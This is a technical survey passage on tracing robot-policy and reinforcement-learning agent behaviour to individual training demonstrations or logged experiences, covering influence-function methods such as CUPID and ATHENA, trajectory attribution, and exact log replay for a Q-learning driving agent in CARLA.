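Evidence from larger models comes mainly from their failures. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered versions of LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks. In the standard test, the tasks are the same as in training except for tiny shifts in where objects start, and the models succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. When *LIBERO-PRO* moved the objects further, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, with the gripper heading for the object's old location. π0.5 did somewhat better, succeeding 38 per cent of the time in one group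 of tasks. When a bottle of salad dressing was removed from the scene, the arm still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed the gripper on nothing.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models memorised action sequences. The grasp at the missing bottle fits that conclusion, but they infer it from behaviour and do not report how close the movements were to particular training recordings, a comparison He and colleagues did report for the cup. A model could also reach for the usual place because it had blended many demonstrations that all ended there, or because it had learned a shortcut from the layout of the scene. It is also unclear which stage of training is responsible. π0 had already learned from a large body of other robot data before it was trained on LIBERO, and the memorisation may come mostly from the later, narrower LIBERO training. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt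 to the Objects They Handle* (2026) took up the question in October 2026.

Measuring the distance from each movement to the LIBERO recordings would help distinguish copying from blending, but it might not yield a useful explanation. If the object is in almost the same place in every recording of a task, the recordings are near-duplicates like A and B, and removing the nearest one would probably change nothing.

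## Tracing a robot arm's failures to individual demonstrations

Deleting the demonstrations that most resemble a robot arm's failures may not prevent those failures, because near-duplicates left in the training data can have the same effect. A more useful measure is how the arm's success rate would change without a given demonstration. *Influence functions* estimate this from a single trained policy, without retraining it for every demonstration. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to study how single data points affect an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. Agia and colleagues built CUPID, a method for robots that uses influence functions to score demonstrations by their effect on whether the arm succeeds.

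### From deleting an example to changing its weight

Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss,

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ, θ),

where ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the error on example zᵢ. Each of the n examples has a weight of 1/n, so deleting one means lowering its weight to zero. The derivation starts with a much smaller change. Add a tiny extra weight ε to one example z, work out how fast the trained parameters begin to move, and assume that they keep moving at that rate all the way to deletion.

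At the lowest point of L, the slope is zero in every direction. With the extra weight on z, the lowest point is where

∇L(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Here ∇, the *gradient*, lists the slope with respect to each parameter. The new term pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error on z. How far they move depends on how sharply L curves: in a steep-sided valley a short step balances the push, but on flat ground it takes a long one. The *Hessian* H, the table of second derivatives of L, records this curvature. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

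dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ).

For any measure of behaviour b, the chain rule then gives

db/dε = −∇b(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Deletion corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the estimated effect of deleting z is this rate times −1/n.

For a policy with one parameter, the estimate is easy to compare with the result of retraining. Suppose the policy ignores its camera and always outputs θ, the training actions are 0, 0, 0 and 4, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(θ − a)². Training gives the mean, θ = 1. For the example with action 4, the gradient is θ − 4 = −3. The Hessian is 1, so the rate is 3, and multiplying by −¼ gives an estimated change of −0.75 from removing that example. Retraining without it gives θ = 0, so the actual change is −1.

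The estimate has the right sign but is a quarter too small, because it holds the curvature fixed. Deleting the 4 lowers the curvature from 1 to 0.75, and dividing −0.75 by 0.75 gives exactly −1. With 100 examples instead of four, the shortfall would be only 1 per cent. The same is not guaranteed for neural networks, because their loss is not a simple parabola.

### Scoring demonstrations by success and failure

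A cloned policy learns to reproduce recorded actions, but its owner cares about whether the task gets done. Agia and colleagues therefore take b to be the policy's expected return, counting a successful rollout as +1 and a failed one as −1. This return depends on friction, contact and much else outside the policy, so nobody can write down its gradient directly. A standard device from reinforcement learning gets around the problem. The gradient of the expected return equals the average, over rollouts, of

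R(τ) Σ ∇ log π(a′ | o′),

where R(τ) is the rollout's +1 or −1 and the sum covers every action a′ that the arm took and the observation o′ it took it on. The engineer can compute the log-probabilities from the network, and only has to watch the robot to find out R.

The score is built from *action influences*, each of which estimates how extra weight on one recorded observation-action pair would change the log-probability of one action in a rollout. To score a demonstration, Agia and colleagues add up the influences of all its pairs on all the actions in a rollout, multiply the total by +1 if the rollout succeeded or −1 if it failed, and average over the rollouts, with a correction for length. If a demonstration's total is 3 for a successful rollout and 5 for a failed one, its score is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so it seems to do more harm than good.

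A failed rollout lowers the scores of the demonstrations behind all of its actions, including the good actions. If the arm approaches a book perfectly and then drops it, the demonstrations that taught the approach are marked down too. Over many rollouts this mostly evens out, because the same approach also occurs in successful rollouts.

Doing this calculation directly is impractical because the Hessian of a policy with 20 million parameters has 400 trillion entries. TRAK, a method that Park and colleagues published in 2023, makes it practical by approximation. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which shrinks the gradient to a few thousand numbers (4,000 in CUPID) while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. It then builds an approximate Hessian from the shrunken gradients. TRAK can also average its scores over several policies trained from different random starts.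 Agia and colleagues used only one policy and expect that more would improve accuracy. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as much computation as training the policy.

Diffusion policies need one more substitution, because they produce an action through many denoising steps and have no simple formula for its probability. Agia and colleagues found that the training loss, the obvious substitute, worked poorly because the training examples with the highest scores rarely resembled the situation in the rollout. Following earlier work on image generators, they replaced both the log-probability and the loss with the squared size of the noise that the network predicts. In that earlier work, this substitute matched the real changes after deleting training data better than the loss did. Still, the final score differs considerably from the derivative that motivated it. They also rejected the loss because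 its top examples looked unlike the rollout, but an influential example need not look similar.

### A rope, a bin and a bookshelf

Agia and colleagues tested CUPID on a real Franka FR3 arm with one camera. Every demonstration succeeded, so they couldn't improve the data just by throwing out failures. They used 25 rollouts to compute the scores for each task and 25 to evaluate each retrained policy. They used CUPID both to remove demonstrations from a training set and to choose which new ones to add.

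In the Figure-8 task, the arm winds a rope around a cleat. The 160 demonstrations came in four quality levels. The best proceed at a steady pace without errors, while the worse ones speed up, slow down and retry. Curation with CUPID improved the success rate by 38 per cent, averaged over tests that removed data and tests that added it. A variant that also penalised demonstrations with erratic influence scores did better.

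In TuckBox, the arm has to get a recycling bin under a shelf. Operators slid the bin in 80 demonstrations, and in the other 40 they first picked it up and set it down in front of the shelf. The trained policy always slid it. Agia and colleagues then changed the distribution of mass inside the bin, a change the camera could not see, and the policy failed every time. After they curated the demonstrations, the arm picked up the bin more often and succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials.

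CUPID did this without any successful rollouts. When every rollout counts as −1, the ranking favours the demonstrations that contributed least to what the arm did. That was enough here because the only other method in the data happened to work. If the operators had also recorded a third method that was equally bad for the altered bin, and the arm had never tried it, those demonstrations would probably have scored well too. The sliding demonstrations showed a method that had worked until someone changed the bin, so they were not mistakes.

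Bookshelf is the task in which a white background led the arm to use the wrong motion. If the target book stands alone, the arm should pull it out horizontally, but if another book lies on top, it should pull vertically so that the upper book doesn't fall. The 120 demonstrations contain both motions equally often, but unevenly across backgrounds:

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
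|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background show a horizontal pull. In tests with this background, the arm often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top, and it succeeded in only 44 per cent of trials. CUPID gave low scores to demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull. Using these scores to remove half of the data weakened the link between background and motion, and the success rate rose to 84 per cent. With 25 trials before the removal and 25 after, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 27 to 63 per cent and 65 to 94 per cent, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain the improvement.

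Demo-SCORE, which Chen, Lessing and colleagues published in 2025, also learns from rollouts but did badly on this task. It trains a classifier to tell states in successful rollouts from states in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations whose states resemble the successful ones. If the arm succeeds with lone books and fails when there is a book on top, the classifier can most easily separate success from failure by detecting the upper book. It then gives low scores to all demonstrations with an upper book, including the vertical pulls the arm most needs to learn from. Deleting those pulls would strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls.

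The stacked book was correlated with failure, but the arm failed because of what it had learned to do in front of a white wall. CUPID avoids the error because it compares demonstrations by their effect on the arm's actions, and the stacked-book demonstrations do not encourage a horizontal pull. Agia and colleagues say only that Demo-SCORE "appears to" attribute the failures to the book. They also tested their own implementation, which learned from 25 rollouts of a single version of the policy, while the original method uses several versions.

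### When poor demonstrations are worth keeping

In the simulated tasks, removing data did not always help. RoboMimic, a standard benchmark, provides 300 demonstrations for each of three tasks, by operators of varying skill, with quality ratings. In Lift, the policy needed only about 15 per cent of the demonstrations to reach its best performance. In Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse. In Transport, a two-arm task, some demonstrations made the policy worse, and the variant of CUPID with the quality penalty outperformed the published diffusion policy using less than a third of the data.

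Human ratings did not reliably predict which demonstrations would help. Agia and colleagues also tried removing the lowest-rated demonstrations first, and success fell in two of the three tasks. DemInf, a rival method that selects diverse and predictable demonstrations, chose higher-rated data than CUPID did, but the resulting policies performed no better and sometimes worse. A clumsy demonstration may still help if it is the only one that starts from an awkward position or shows how to recover from a slip.

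The scores rank demonstrations but do not show how many to delete, so an engineer who does not know whether a task is more like Square or Transport has to try several numbers.

### How far the scores identify causes

The best evidence that CUPID finds causes comes from retraining. Agia and colleagues changed the data, retrained the policy and saw the arm behave differently, while other ways of removing the same amount of data from Bookshelf gave almost no improvement. However, they removed many demonstrations at a time, so the result supports a claim such as "this half of the data made the policy worse" much better than "demonstration 17 caused the failure".

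The scores are also noisy when there are few rollouts, since each demonstration's score is an average of positive and negative numbers. Agia and colleagues repeated the simulated experiments with 1 to 100 rollouts. The quality of the chosen data stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts in Lift and Square, and after 50 to 100 in Transport. They point out that curation only requires helpful demonstrations to rank above harmful ones, which takes fewer rollouts than measuring each effect precisely. Explaining a particular demonstration's effect would need the more precise measurement.

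Adding up scores also ignores interactions between demonstrations. In the one-parameter policy, suppose the training actions are 0, 0, 4 and 4, with a mean of 2. The influence estimate for deleting either 4 is −0.5, which adds up to −1 for both, but deleting both moves the output by −2. Exact retraining for each deletion would not fix this, because deleting one 4 moves the output by about −0.67, and twice that is only −1.33. The first deletion has less effect because the other 4 still raises the mean, just as the second nearby cup recording could replace the first. Agia and colleagues list this among CUPID's limitations and expect it to matter more when many demonstrations are chosen.

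Researchers questioned the use of influence functions in deep networks before roboticists adopted them. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones, and that their accuracy depended on factors such as the network's width and how strongly training penalised large weights. One reason for the errors is that the derivation assumes training has reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but engineers usually stop training a large network before then.

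In 2022, Bae, Ng and colleagues confirmed that influence functions often predict the results of retraining poorly. But they found that the functions predict fairly well what happens if one starts from the trained network and changes the weight of one example while keeping the network's parameters and predictions close to what they were. This may be enough to find mislabelled examples, but it does not tell an engineer what the robot would have learned if nobody had recorded the demonstration. More recent methods avoid the assumption about minima by differentiating through the steps of training, and researchers have applied one of them to robotics.

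### Scores without rollouts, and scores for larger models

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2025) addresses the different problem of choosing which recordings from a huge collection made by other laboratories to add to a few demonstrations of a new task for training. It fits a *datamodel*, a formula that predicts how well a policy would perform if trained on a given part of the data. The formula is a sum with one score for each piece of data. DataMIL measures performance by error on held-out demonstrations of the new task, so it requires no rollouts.

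Dass and colleagues compute the scores in two ways. The first, regression, is close to brute force. For MetaWorld, a set of 50 simulated tasks, they trained 10,000 small policies, each on a random tenth of the data, and fitted the scores to the results. This took 60 to 70 hours on one graphics processor, and they could reuse the policies for all 50 tasks. For larger policies they use *metagradients*, which track how each example's weight affects the outcome through the actual training steps. In practice they track only the last 100 steps. This takes three to five times as long as ordinary training. For about 300,000 recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection, it took three to four days on four graphics processors.

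Error on held-out demonstrations is a questionable substitute for success rate, because small errors can build up over a rollout. Dass and colleagues tested this substitute on a MetaWorld task by also fitting a datamodel to actual success rates, and the data chosen that way produced only slightly better policies. On real robots, DataMIL's choices led to an average success rate of 61 per cent, against 40 per cent for the best method that selects by similarity. On ten simulated LIBERO tasks, DataMIL led by only 37.8 to 36.4 per cent. The recordings that DataMIL ranked highest and lowest often looked alike and came from the same kind of robot, so a search for similar images could return helpful and harmful recordings together.

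Dass and colleagues found that the effect of a single recorded moment was too noisy to estimate well, so they score short segments or whole demonstrations. Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, attribute part of this noise to averaging over validation moments. A recorded grasp has little to do with most moments in a validation demonstration, so averaging over all of them hides its effect on the one where it matters. They compare the gradient of each training moment with that of every validation moment, keep only the highest similarity, and average these maxima over the training demonstration. They also leave out the Hessian and compare only the directions of the gradients.

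This worked well for telling good demonstrations from failed ones, which is easier than CUPID's task, where all the demonstrations had succeeded. From 60 good and 40 failed attempts to grasp a banana, the method assembled a set in which 83.6 per cent of the recorded moments came from good attempts. The policy trained on that set succeeded in 86.7 per cent of trials, against 56.7 per cent for the next-best method. Lee and colleagues also found that averaging instead of taking the maximum made the results worse. They tested this only within their own method, without running CUPID or DataMIL, so it is limited evidence against either.

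Their rankings were fairly stable when they repeated the procedure with three random seeds. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.77. A stable ranking can still be a poor one, since a competing method that selects by visual motion scored 0.70 but chose less useful data. Because the score uses maxima, it measures how closely a demonstration's effect on the network matches something desirable, and it cannot be converted into a predicted change in success.

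*ATHENA* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) keeps CUPID's weighting of rollouts by success and failure but makes the method fast enough for π0, which has 3.3 billion parameters. In most layers, the gradient is the product of two much shorter lists of numbers, one for the layer's inputs and one for its errors. ATHENA shrinks each list separately, without building the full gradient, and keeps only the main directions of the approximate Hessian. For 50 tasks, the computation took 25.7 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 8,055 for the team's own version without these shortcuts, though the robot still has to perform the rollouts.

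Xu and colleagues found in tests on six real tasks that raw scores cannot be compared between tasks. When they ranked all 720 demonstrations in a single list and kept two thirds, they kept 115 of the 120 for picking fruit but only 13 of the 120 for stacking bowls. They now rank each demonstration separately by its effect on its own task and on the others, then combine the two ranks. The policy trained on the resulting two thirds succeeded in 68 per cent of trials, against 60 per cent with all the data and 50 per cent with a random two thirds. With 25 trials per task, the gain over using all the data is 102 successes against 90, which could be due to chance, but the gain over random selection is more convincing.

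| Method | What the score estimates | What it needs besides training data | Reported cost of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Change in average success | Rollouts marked as success or failure | About the same as training the policy |
| DataMIL | Change in error on held-out demonstrations | 5 to 40 demonstrations of the new task | 3 to 5 times ordinary training, with metagradients |
| Quality over Quantity | Best match between gradients | 10 to 20 good demonstrations, or rollouts | Gradients for part of the network, no Hessian |
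| ATHENA | Change in average success, converted to ranks | Rollouts for every task | 25.7 hours for 50 tasks, on one graphics processor |

### Improving a dataset and explaining one action

Agia's doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), presents CUPID as a way to interpret a policy by tracing its successes and failures to training demonstrations. The original CUPID article presents it mainly as a way to choose data. The experiments support the second use more strongly, because they measure whether policies succeed more often after curation.

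A ranking can improve a dataset without explaining any particular failure, because it can be right on average and still misplace many demonstrations. Data chosen for one policy can also help another. Agia and colleagues improved π0 with data picked using scores from small diffusion policies. When Xu and colleagues removed a tenth of the data using π0's scores, π0's success rate in the standard simulated tests rose from 43.4 to 44.7 per cent, while that of its successor, π0.5, rose from 57.0 to 67.3 per cent. Part of what these scores measure therefore seems to be a general property of the demonstrations, but explaining why π0 made a certain movement requires evidence about π0 itself.

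To explain a single action, an engineer would have to use the action influence itself, before CUPID averages it over rollouts. Suppose the arm has just pulled a book horizontally and the one on top has fallen. The engineer can rank all the demonstrations by their influence on the arm's movement at the moment the pull began. This leaves out the good approach that came before, which CUPID would count as part of the failure. But it loses the averaging that makes CUPID's rankings usable, and influence estimates for a single moment are the noisiest.

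The resulting list might contain forty horizontal pulls in front of a white wall. Each is a correct demonstration, so the list explains the failure only once someone notices what the demonstrations have in common. Agia and colleagues could see the pattern at once because they had arranged the backgrounds themselves. In an ordinary dataset, the shared feature could be the time of day, the operator or a scratch on the table, and CUPID does not help find it. Agia and colleagues leave interpreting influential demonstrations to future work.

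The engineer can at least test the list by deleting the forty demonstrations and retraining, as with the atlas. As a control, the engineer also retrains after deleting forty demonstrations at random. Each new policy is then given the camera images from the moment before the pull. If the horizontal pull becomes much rarer only when the listed demonstrations are removed, they helped cause it. If it stays just as common, the estimates may have been wrong, or the policy may have learned the same habit from the remaining demonstrations.

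## A driving agent whose choices are traced to its past mistakes

Deleting a demonstration from a cloned policy's training set leaves the other demonstrations unchanged, because people recorded them before training began. A reinforcement learning agent, however, collects most of its training data itself. If a simulated car leaves the road at a junction, the penalty changes its policy, and the new policy determines which manoeuvres the car tries next. Without that accident, much of the later data would have been different. To work out what the accident contributed to the finished policy, an engineer has to decide what would have happened otherwise.

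### Retraining without a group of runs

This problem doesn't arise if the agent never collects data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, called trajectories, and acts only after training. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) used this setting to trace an agent's decisions to the trajectories it had learned from.

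Ideally, the researchers would find the smallest set of trajectories whose absence changes a decision. Testing every subset would mean training a new agent for each, and even 60 trajectories have more than a billion billion subsets, so they delete trajectories in groups. A sequence model turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups trajectories with similar numbers. For each group, they train a new agent on all the other trajectories, with the same algorithm, settings and starting weights. To explain a decision, they give the same state to all the new agents and see which choose actions furthest from the original. If several tie, they attribute the decision to the group whose removal changes the dataset least, which they judge by comparing numerical summaries of the dataset with and without that group.

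They tested this in a small grid world, in the Atari submarine game Seaquest and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The groups had recognisable themes, such as falling into lava, refilling oxygen or taking long strides. In one grid-world example, the agent moved right, and two of the three trajectories given to explain this ran through distant parts of the grid. That is plausible because in reinforcement learning the value of a move depends on what lies further along the route, which other trajectories may have explored.

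The Seaquest results are harder to accept as explanations. Deshmukh and colleagues trained a new agent without each of the eight groups in turn, and each one disagreed with the original agent about 90 to 94 per cent of the time. If removing any group changes nearly every action, a changed action is weak evidence that a particular group mattered. Many groups also tie, because a discrete action either differs or doesn't, and the tie-break then decides which group is credited. The two groups whose removal changed the dataset least received 57 per cent of the attributions, although the agents trained without them had slightly higher estimated returns than the original. Removing another group cut the estimated return from 86 to 3, yet that group received only 3 per cent of the attributions. Retraining several times on the complete data would show how often the action changes by chance.

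Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who understood the grid world to pick the trajectory that best explained an action. The participants chose one of the method's trajectories 70 per cent of the time. When they could select every relevant trajectory, nine selected one of the attributed trajectories, but they selected another no more often than a random trajectory. The researchers take the agreement as a sign that the attributions are sensible and the disagreement as a sign that people need such tools. However, the study measured only whether people agreed with the method, so neither result shows that the method found the real influences on the agent's actions.

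Two teams repeated the work. Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, found partial support for the claims that training on fewer trajectories lowers the estimated return, that trajectories in a group share high-level patterns, and that distant trajectories influence decisions. They could not confirm a fourth claim, that people correctly identify the attributed trajectories, because the original experiments were too limited. Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*, were more positive about the method's effectiveness, though they had to rewrite the code for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Their larger human study suggested that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

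Later methods look at shorter stretches of behaviour but lose part of the link to training data. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that a long trajectory can contain several distinct behaviours. They divide the data into segments, train a separate clone on each kind of behaviour, and attribute an action to the clone whose output is closest. This explains the action by similarity, because they never test what the agent would do without the segment. Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, retrain without each group of data, but the groups come from new runs of the finished agent, and the retrained policies imitate it. Like a tree distilled from a network, the result describes how the agent behaves but doesn't identify which of its original experiences led to that behaviour.

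### Replaying the log without the accidents

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trace an agent's decisions to single moments of its training. The agent drives a car in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and its policy is simple enough that they can compute exactly how it changes when they remove part of its training log.

The policy is a table that holds a value for each of nine actions in every state. A state is a combination of seven measurements, including speed, position in the lane and distance to an object, each rounded to one of a few levels. The actions combine steering left, straight or right with throttle, coasting or braking. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent looks up its state and takes the action with the highest value.

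*Q-learning*, a standard form of reinforcement learning, fills in the table. Suppose action a in state s earns reward r and leads to state s′. The program then changes the entry for s and a:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the new state. The update moves the old value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the run has ended, there is no next action, so the value moves towards the reward alone. The step size α is the fraction of that distance it moves. At the nth update of an entry, α is n^(−0.6), so it is 1 at the first update and about 0.06 at the hundredth.

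The car earns 1 point for each metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and loses 0.1 per decision. It loses 100 points for leaving the road, which also ends the run. It loses 1 point for lesser hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane or failing to yield to a pedestrian, and the run continues. Irfan and colleagues call any logged update that involves such a safety or task event a *bad experience*.

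The log contains every update in order, with its step size. Irfan and colleagues return to the initial table and apply the logged updates again, recomputing each one from the values in the new table. They do this under three conditions:

- FULL applies all the updates and reproduces the trained table exactly.
- SKIP leaves out the bad experiences.
- NEUTRALIZE keeps the bad experiences but removes their penalties, so a run that left the road still ends there, at no cost.

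An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions differ. Suppose an action has the value 40 after its first update, and on its second the car advances 1 metre and leaves the road. The reward is 1 − 0.1 − 100 = −99.1 and the step size is 0.66. Under FULL, the value falls to 40 + 0.66 × (−99.1 − 40), or about −52. Under SKIP, it stays at 40. Under NEUTRALIZE, the −100 is removed, so the reward is 0.9, but the value still falls to about 14 because the run ended and the car could collect no further reward.

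The agent trained in six stages of increasing difficulty, with some demonstrations from a rule-based driver. The last stage is a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. Irfan and colleagues tested each table from 40 starting positions that they had not used in training:

| Stage | FULL | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
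| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are goals reached out of 40. In each row, the replay changes only the updates from that stage. For the full task, it changes only the updates from the final 1,200 training runs. The agent's initial table therefore still contains everything it learned earlier.

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experience. This is probably because NEUTRALIZE still rewards the agent for progress it made while doing something dangerous, so the agent can learn to favor the dangerous action. From one starting position, FULL stopped for the pedestrian, while NEUTRALIZE hit them.

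Irfan and colleagues saw SKIP fail in another way in CliffWalking, a small test problem where the agent has to walk along the edge of a cliff. Every entry in the agent's table of action values starts at 0. With the falls in the log, the value of stepping off the cliff from the starting position was −109.17. Without them, it stayed at 0, and the agent stepped off repeatedly until time ran out. Skipping an accident may leave an agent overvaluing an action because it has no record of trying it.

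The drop from 33 to 0 on the full task is too large to be luck in the choice of starting positions. But it may have come from the amount of data removed rather than from the accidents in particular. Bad experiences made up 22 per cent of the updates (75,614 of 344,627), and removing that much of any log could ruin a policy. Irfan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison. They also trained the agent only once per stage, so an agent from another training run might depend on its accidents more or less.

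### A road departure in episode 435

To explain individual decisions, Irfan and colleagues examined the last two seconds before SKIP or NEUTRALIZE failed and picked the last moment at which FULL would have acted differently. They then asked why FULL preferred its own action, A, to the failing policy's action, B. After merging repeated cases, they had 47 such decisions. For each, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal (or neutralisation, if NEUTRALIZE had failed) made FULL stop choosing A.

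The search found a group for all 47 decisions, and for 46 of them FULL switched to B. The median group size was one. In 29 of the 46 cases, the group consisted of earlier attempts at B in the same state that had ended with the agent touching the lane edge, swerving into the oncoming lane or leaving the road. In another 15, the bad experiences came from the state that B led to.

One of these decisions, which Irfan and colleagues use as their running example, was to steer left and brake at a junction when the failing policy drove straight on with the throttle open. In training episode 435, driving straight in this state had taken the car off the road. The difference between the values of the two actions shows what that experience contributed:

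| Treatment of the road departure | Value of left + brake minus value of straight + throttle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 6.14 | Left + brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Left + brake |
| Removed | −1.49 | Straight + throttle |

Restoring the experience without its penalty raises the margin by 1.97, mostly because the run ended and the agent could earn nothing more. Restoring the penalty adds another 5.66. The penalty accounts for most of the margin, but the agent would still have turned left without it.

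The accident was only one of many experiences that shaped the choice. It lowered the value of driving straight from 41.65 to 32.53. The step-size rule implies that a drop of 9.12 after a penalty of 100 was roughly the hundredth update of that entry. The explanation omits the earlier updates, which had produced the value of 41.65. The accident was enough to change the agent's choice because the two actions were otherwise close in value.

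Near ties were common in the full task. On test drives, the median gap between the two highest values was 0.009, so a small change to the log could reverse many choices. Four of the 47 decisions were exact ties that the program settled by the order in which it listed the actions. In five decisions, the agent had never tried the chosen action in that state during the stage, so only the alternative's record could have changed.

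Irfan and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, removing the same number of other bad experiences at random never changed the choice. This test is easy to pass with a table, because most updates affect entries unrelated to the decision. The second control, removing ordinary experiences of B in the same state, is more informative. It was possible for 26 decisions and changed the choice in 6, so some decisions depend on uneventful driving as well as on accidents. Neither control tests the successes of A. An agent may turn left because left turns went well, and a search limited to bad experiences would miss that reason.

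The explained decisions also come from the failing policy's route, and FULL itself had passed through the same state in only 38 of 140 cases. To see whether the decisions mattered for driving, Irfan and colleagues let the failing policy drive up to the critical moment and then gave FULL control. FULL reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid trials. In the other six, the handover came one to four steps before the car left the road, too late for FULL to recover. Without the explaining experiences, FULL failed in all nine trials, in the same way and after the same number of steps as the failing policy. Three successes are a small sample, but they show that a few logged accidents can sometimes determine whether the car completes the route.

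### If the accident had never happened

Exact replay assumes that the agent's later experiences would have been the same without the accident in episode 435, but they would probably have been different. Driving straight would still have been valued at 41.65, so the car might well have tried it again at the next opportunity, left the road and learned the same lesson a little later.

In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) distinguishes two ways to reduce or remove an experience's effect. Both lower the weight of the update at time t from its normal value of 1, and a weight of 0 makes the learner ignore the experience altogether. *Replay* then trains the altered learner on the same later data. *Intervention* keeps the history up to time t and lets the altered learner collect new data from there. In offline learning, the two agree on average because the learner doesn't affect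 the later data.

For the junction, suppose only the car's next approach matters, and let the outcome be the probability that the finished policy takes the turn safely. These numbers are invented:

| Next approach | Probability with the accident | Probability without it | Final safety with the accident | Final safety without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the road again | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
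| Stays on the road | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Replay uses the probabilities from the original training run, so ignoring the accident changes the final safety by 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which makes the accident look indispensable. Under intervention, the car has a 0.9 chance of having a second accident and learning the same thing from it, so the final safety is 0.9 instead of 1, a change of only −0.1. The case resembles the two nearly identical recordings of a cup, except that here the agent would produce the second example itself.

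Rege proves a general version for small changes in weight:

influence under intervention = average influence under replay + Σ Q̇(c) F(c).

The sum is over every possible future c. Q̇(c) is the rate at which that future's probability changes with the weight, and F(c) is how well the learner does at the end of it. Replay omits the second term. In the junction example, which removes the update completely, the corresponding term is 0.8.

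More replays cannot show how the world's response changes when the learner changes. Rege constructs learning problems that give identical results under replay for every possible future but different answers under intervention. In these problems, every future is equally likely at the start. Replay and intervention can even give answers with opposite signs. In Rege's example, a learner choosing between two options picks the worse one and gets nothing. On a fixed log, this experience seems to have harmed the final policy, but it also pushed the learner towards the better option in the next round.

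Rege also identifies conditions under which replay is enough, or nearly enough. In his two-option problem, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the learner keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either option. This result offers little reassurance about the driving agent, because its preferred action switches abruptly when one value overtakes another.

Another result applies when the learner affects future data only through its actions. An analyst who knows the learner's update rule and action probabilities can then reweight the logged futures by how likely the altered learner would have been to produce them, relative to the original. A simulated car nearly meets this condition, but the weights soon become unmanageable. An agent that picks at random among nine actions a tenth of the time, and otherwise takes its preferred action, takes the preferred one with a probability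 of 0.911 and each of the others with 0.011. If the altered agent prefers the logged action and the original did not, that decision multiplies the weight by 82. Three such decisions multiply it by about 550,000.

As a compromise, Rege lets the change affect the future for a limited number of rounds, then holds the data-generating process at its original form. He derives a bound on the error from stopping early, but computing the bound requires knowing how strongly the environment reacts to the learner.

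With a simulator, an engineer could also test the intervention directly by restoring the table from just before the accident in episode 435, skipping that one update, and continuing training several times with fresh exploration. A second set of runs from the same point, with the update included, would show how much the final policy varies by chance. If the agent still learned to turn left in most of the runs without the update, the accident would explain why this particular trained agent turns left, but not why agents trained this way usually do.

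Irfan and colleagues claim only that their results show the effect of editing a fixed log. They write that retraining would also change the agent's exploration and the interventions of its rule-based teacher. The effect of editing the log is the right thing to measure for a developer who wants to know where a value in the finished table came from, and exact replay computes it without approximation.

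### From a table to a neural network

Explaining a decision with a small group of updates depends on the table as well as the log. An update changes one table entry directly and affects others only when later updates use that entry. In a neural network, every update changes weights that the policy uses in many states, so skipping the accident at the junction could slightly alter how the car approaches a pedestrian. Each later update would also start from different weights. Researchers could still replay the log, but each test would amount to another training run, and the smallest group that changes a decision might be large or have no common theme.

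The table loses detail because its seven measurements are rounded, so different physical situations can share the same state. The road departure in episode 435 may therefore have happened in a place that looked quite different from the one where the agent now turns left. A network that receives camera images could distinguish the two places, but it might also treat them alike for reasons nobody can determine by inspecting its weights.

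For networks, researchers usually estimate the effects, as CUPID does with influence functions. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), for example, compare gradients to find which records in an agent's most recent batch of experience influenced an action. In Rege's terms, this is a local approximation, because it considers only a short stretch of training. Irfan and colleagues suggest using their exact results to check such estimates. These checks would be valuable even if practical cars never use a table to choose their actions, because an estimator that cannot find the accident in episode 435, where the correct answer is known, deserves little trust on a network.

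### Explaining by the source of reward

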